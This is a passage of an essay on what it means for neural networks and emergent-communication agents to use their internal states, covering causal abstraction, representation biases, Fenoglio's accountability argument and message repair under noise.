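Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The last result occurs because different pairs can use the same token for different states. Token 4 might stand for state 2 in one pair and state 0 in another. An agent from the second pair that receives a 4 from the first will then act as if its partner's state were 0. The token is correct only under the sender's code, much as "burro" means "donkey" in Spanish but "butter" in Italian.

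The evidence for use is a little indirect, because the researchers probed the agent's memory for its partner's state but silenced the messages that fed the memory instead of erasing the state from it. The evidence that agents use their memory of their own state is also indirect. A probe could read that state from memory at every step with 100% accuracy, and the agents acted correctly on it 97.5% of the time, long after they could last see it. They must have stored it in some form that they used, but the probe may have read a different one.

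### What four disciplines mean by use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It separates four things that people may require of an internal state: that it carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it.

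A representation can contain information that isn't useful, or useful information that is hard to decode. A rat looking for food in a maze may have detailed information about the texture of the walls, which is useless until it wants to climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, which would be useful, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could read it.

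Computer scientists often call any function of the input a representation, and then look for representations that help with a task. A neuroscientist may start with a correlation between a stimulus and the activity of some neurons, but calling that activity a neural code often implies that other parts of the brain use it. When neuroscientists test whether a simple decoder can read a property, they are asking about the format of the information. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more than information before they call something a representation, and some philosophers reserve the word for states that a system uses in its behaviour. Baker and colleagues think these concepts suit different research projects and don't choose between them. They say they may not all agree on one definition themselves.

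Whether a theory of meaning includes use affects whether it can account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that swap left and right might reach to the left for a cup on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so a theory that mentions only information gives no grounds for saying that they misrepresent where it is. Harding's conditions do, because they include what the person does with the states.

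Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, also separate use from the statistics. They ask what would show that a brain response represents the ripeness of an apple. One requirement is sensitivity, the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes:

sensitivity = I(ripeness; response) / H(ripeness)

H is the uncertainty in bits and I is the mutual information. If half the apples are ripe and the response always distinguishes them, the sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. But activity that spilled over from a neighbouring brain area could also score 1, even if nothing in the brain used it. If all the ripe apples were red, the response could also be to colour. Researchers could check this by including ripe green apples, but that would not show whether the brain used the response.

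### Maps that fit anything

Interventions can show that a network uses a state, but they don't settle what it uses the state for. One popular method, causal abstraction, tries to match a network with a simple algorithm. For example, a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". An algorithm could note whether the two people are mentioned in the order ABBA or ABAB and answer "Juana" or "Kristi" accordingly. To test whether the model works like this, researchers do the following:

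1. Choose a map that converts the model's activations into new variables, one of which is supposed to hold the order of the names.
2. Run the model on another sentence, with the other order, and copy the value of that variable into the run on the original sentence.
3. Convert the variables back into activations and let the model finish.
4. Check whether it now gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change, which here is "Kristi".

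The score is the share of such swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any network that solves a task will get a perfect score for any algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

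Roughly, this works because each state then uniquely identifies its input. A complicated enough map can recover both inputs from their states, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the test reveals nothing about the network. Max Newman made much the same objection to Bertrand Russell, using lists of pairs instead of maps.

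The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on language models with random weights, and it scored 100% although the models couldn't do the task. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but their most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. The proof doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

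One reply is to restrict the maps. Most researchers already allow only linear maps, which roughly means the maps can rotate the activations but not bend them. With these maps, the score for the 410-million-parameter model rose as the model learned the task, as it should. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't justify the restriction formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task themselves. If a network stores a property in a non-linear form, linear maps could also miss it.

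A better restriction is that the map must work on new cases. The flexible map scored badly on test sentences with names that were absent from its training sentences. If it had captured how the model keeps track of names, it should have worked on new ones. Researchers can also apply this requirement without knowing the network's format beforehand.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request shows that refusal is decodable, and changing the activations to make the model refuse shows that the change works on the prompts tested, but neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite Quine and Davidson, and compare the problem to interpreting a stranger's word that might mean a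 low temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical.

### Equal use, unequal traces

The states a network uses most may not be the easiest to find. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence of this from experiments in 2024. In one, a network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, an easy one whose answer depended linearly on the input and a hard one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the answers, the easy question explained over 50% of the variation in activations and the hard one only about 5%.

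For example, suppose that a unit's activation is 3E + H, where E and H are each 1 for yes and −1 for no. The four possible activations are 4, 2, −2 and −4. E accounts for nine times as much variance as H, because variance scales with the square of the coefficient. Yet H is just as useful as E if a second unit's activation is 3E − H, because the next layer can then recover H by subtracting the second activation from the first and halving the result.

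Common methods of analysis treat variance as a sign of importance, so they mostly detect the easy feature. When the researchers compared whole networks, those that answered both questions looked very similar to those that answered only the easy one, and very different from those that answered only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. A neuroscientist who compared a brain with a network in this way could conclude that the two do the same thing when they share only the simplest part of it.

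This gap has at least two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, in several ways, and each leaves a different pattern.

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An observer without the key could record every step and see nothing that resembled the numbers, although the computation depended on them throughout. Nobody has suggested that brains work like this, but the example shows that a system can make full use of information that is very hard to find in its states.

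### Use without a practice

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and found exactly how a network uses each of its states, a follower of Wittgenstein could still object that this is the wrong kind of use. The parts of a clock use each other's movements, but a cog that slips hasn't broken a rule. On this view, using a word means taking part in a practice in which people can correct each other's use of it.

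Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, published in July, argues that language models don't take part in such practices. He describes conversations with them as a new kind of language game in which only one side has norms. This asymmetry has three parts:

- Only the person who receives the output enforces its correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what happens as a result.
- The output counts as a reason, a piece of evidence or an answer only if people take it up as one.

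Fenoglio adopts the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that saying something means making a commitment that others can challenge. Suppose a model tells a traveller that her train leaves at 9:15 when it leaves at 8:15, and she misses it. She may complain to the company that runs the model, and the model can produce an apology, but nobody can hold the model to what it said.

One objection is that models often correct people, for instance by pointing out a mistake in a sum. Fenoglio would answer that this counts as a correction only when somebody accepts it. He also denies that better models would make a difference, because his criterion is "not behavioral but positional". A speaker can make a commitment only from a position where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where the speaker bears the consequences. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system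 in that position.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that large models have learned enough about language to show mastery in normal usage. They add that probes and interventions reveal hierarchical structure in the models' states, of the kind that linguists use to describe grammar. Fenoglio could accept all of this, since he distinguishes competence from standing. But if a model has mastered the use of a word, anyone who holds simply that meaning is use has to explain what else the word's meaning requires.

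Fenoglio answers that meaning requires accountability, which seems too demanding. A two-year-old who says "dog" can't yet be held responsible for much, but she seems to mean dogs. He could reply that adults correct her and that she is growing into the practice. But developers also correct models during training, and users correct them in conversation, so the standards come from others in both cases. His argument is much stronger as an account of who is to blame when the traveller misses her train.

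### Agents that repair their messages

Fenoglio writes about models that talk to people, so his argument doesn't directly cover agents that develop a code between themselves. Wu and Xiao's June 2026 study is a good test case because their agents had learned no human language. Wu and Xiao wanted to study structures that might be relevant to consciousness, and they take no position on whether the agents experience anything.

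They then added noise to the channel, which replaced a quarter of the tokens at random. Each agent received an echo of its own last message as the channel had sent it. Agents received a small penalty for speaking, so they had a reason to stay silent once they had got their message across. The experiment tested whether an agent would speak up when the echo differed from what it had tried to send.

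The researchers trained separate agents with four kinds of feedback. They then altered an agent's own token in the feedback and measured how much more likely the agent was to speak at the next step.

| Feedback | Increase in the chance of speaking, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its own last message | 23.1 |
| None | 0.0 |
| Its own message from a different game | 0.0 |
| Both agents' messages, in random order and without labels | 23.5 |

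The third row rules out the possibility that agents respond to any odd token on that input. In the fourth case, an agent had to work out which of the two messages was its own. From an agent's memory, a probe could read the token the agent had intended to send with 100% accuracy, but the token that went out with only 75%. The agent therefore had a record of its intended token that it could compare with the echo.

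When the researchers forced an error at step 2, the sender's repair in its next message raised the receiver's accuracy about the sender's state by 7.5 percentage points compared with silence. The gain was about as large compared with a token that the same sender had used in a different game, so the benefit came from the message's content. After an error at step 3, when the receiver usually knew the state already, repairs had almost no value and the senders rarely made them.

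Correctness requires a standard that an agent can fail to meet, not just a regularity in what it tends to do. The agents' codes provide such a standard, because each pair settled on its own code, as David Lewis's lookout and rider did with their lanterns, and a token can be wrong by that code. The sender also treats a garbled message as something to fix, which a clock doesn't do with a slipped cog.

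But the sender repairs only the transmission. It never signals that its partner has used a token wrongly, and the two can't dispute what a token should stand for. Their weights were fixed during the tests, so an agent paired with one that used a different code could not learn it. Even during training, most of the reward was shared, so one agent's mistake counted against both, and nothing singled out the one responsible. This is quite different from the sanctions Fenoglio has in mind.

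The study also contains a real version of Saul Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quus". The agents trained with contexts from 0 to 5. When the researchers tried contexts 6, 7 and 8, the messages still carried the sender's state, but the actions were right only about as often as guesses. The agents may have learned to add the three numbers and made mistakes with the new contexts, or they may have learned a different rule that covered only the old contexts. Their behaviour fits both descriptions. Wu and Xiao can call the new actions wrong because they wrote the rule for the reward, which the agents could not consult.
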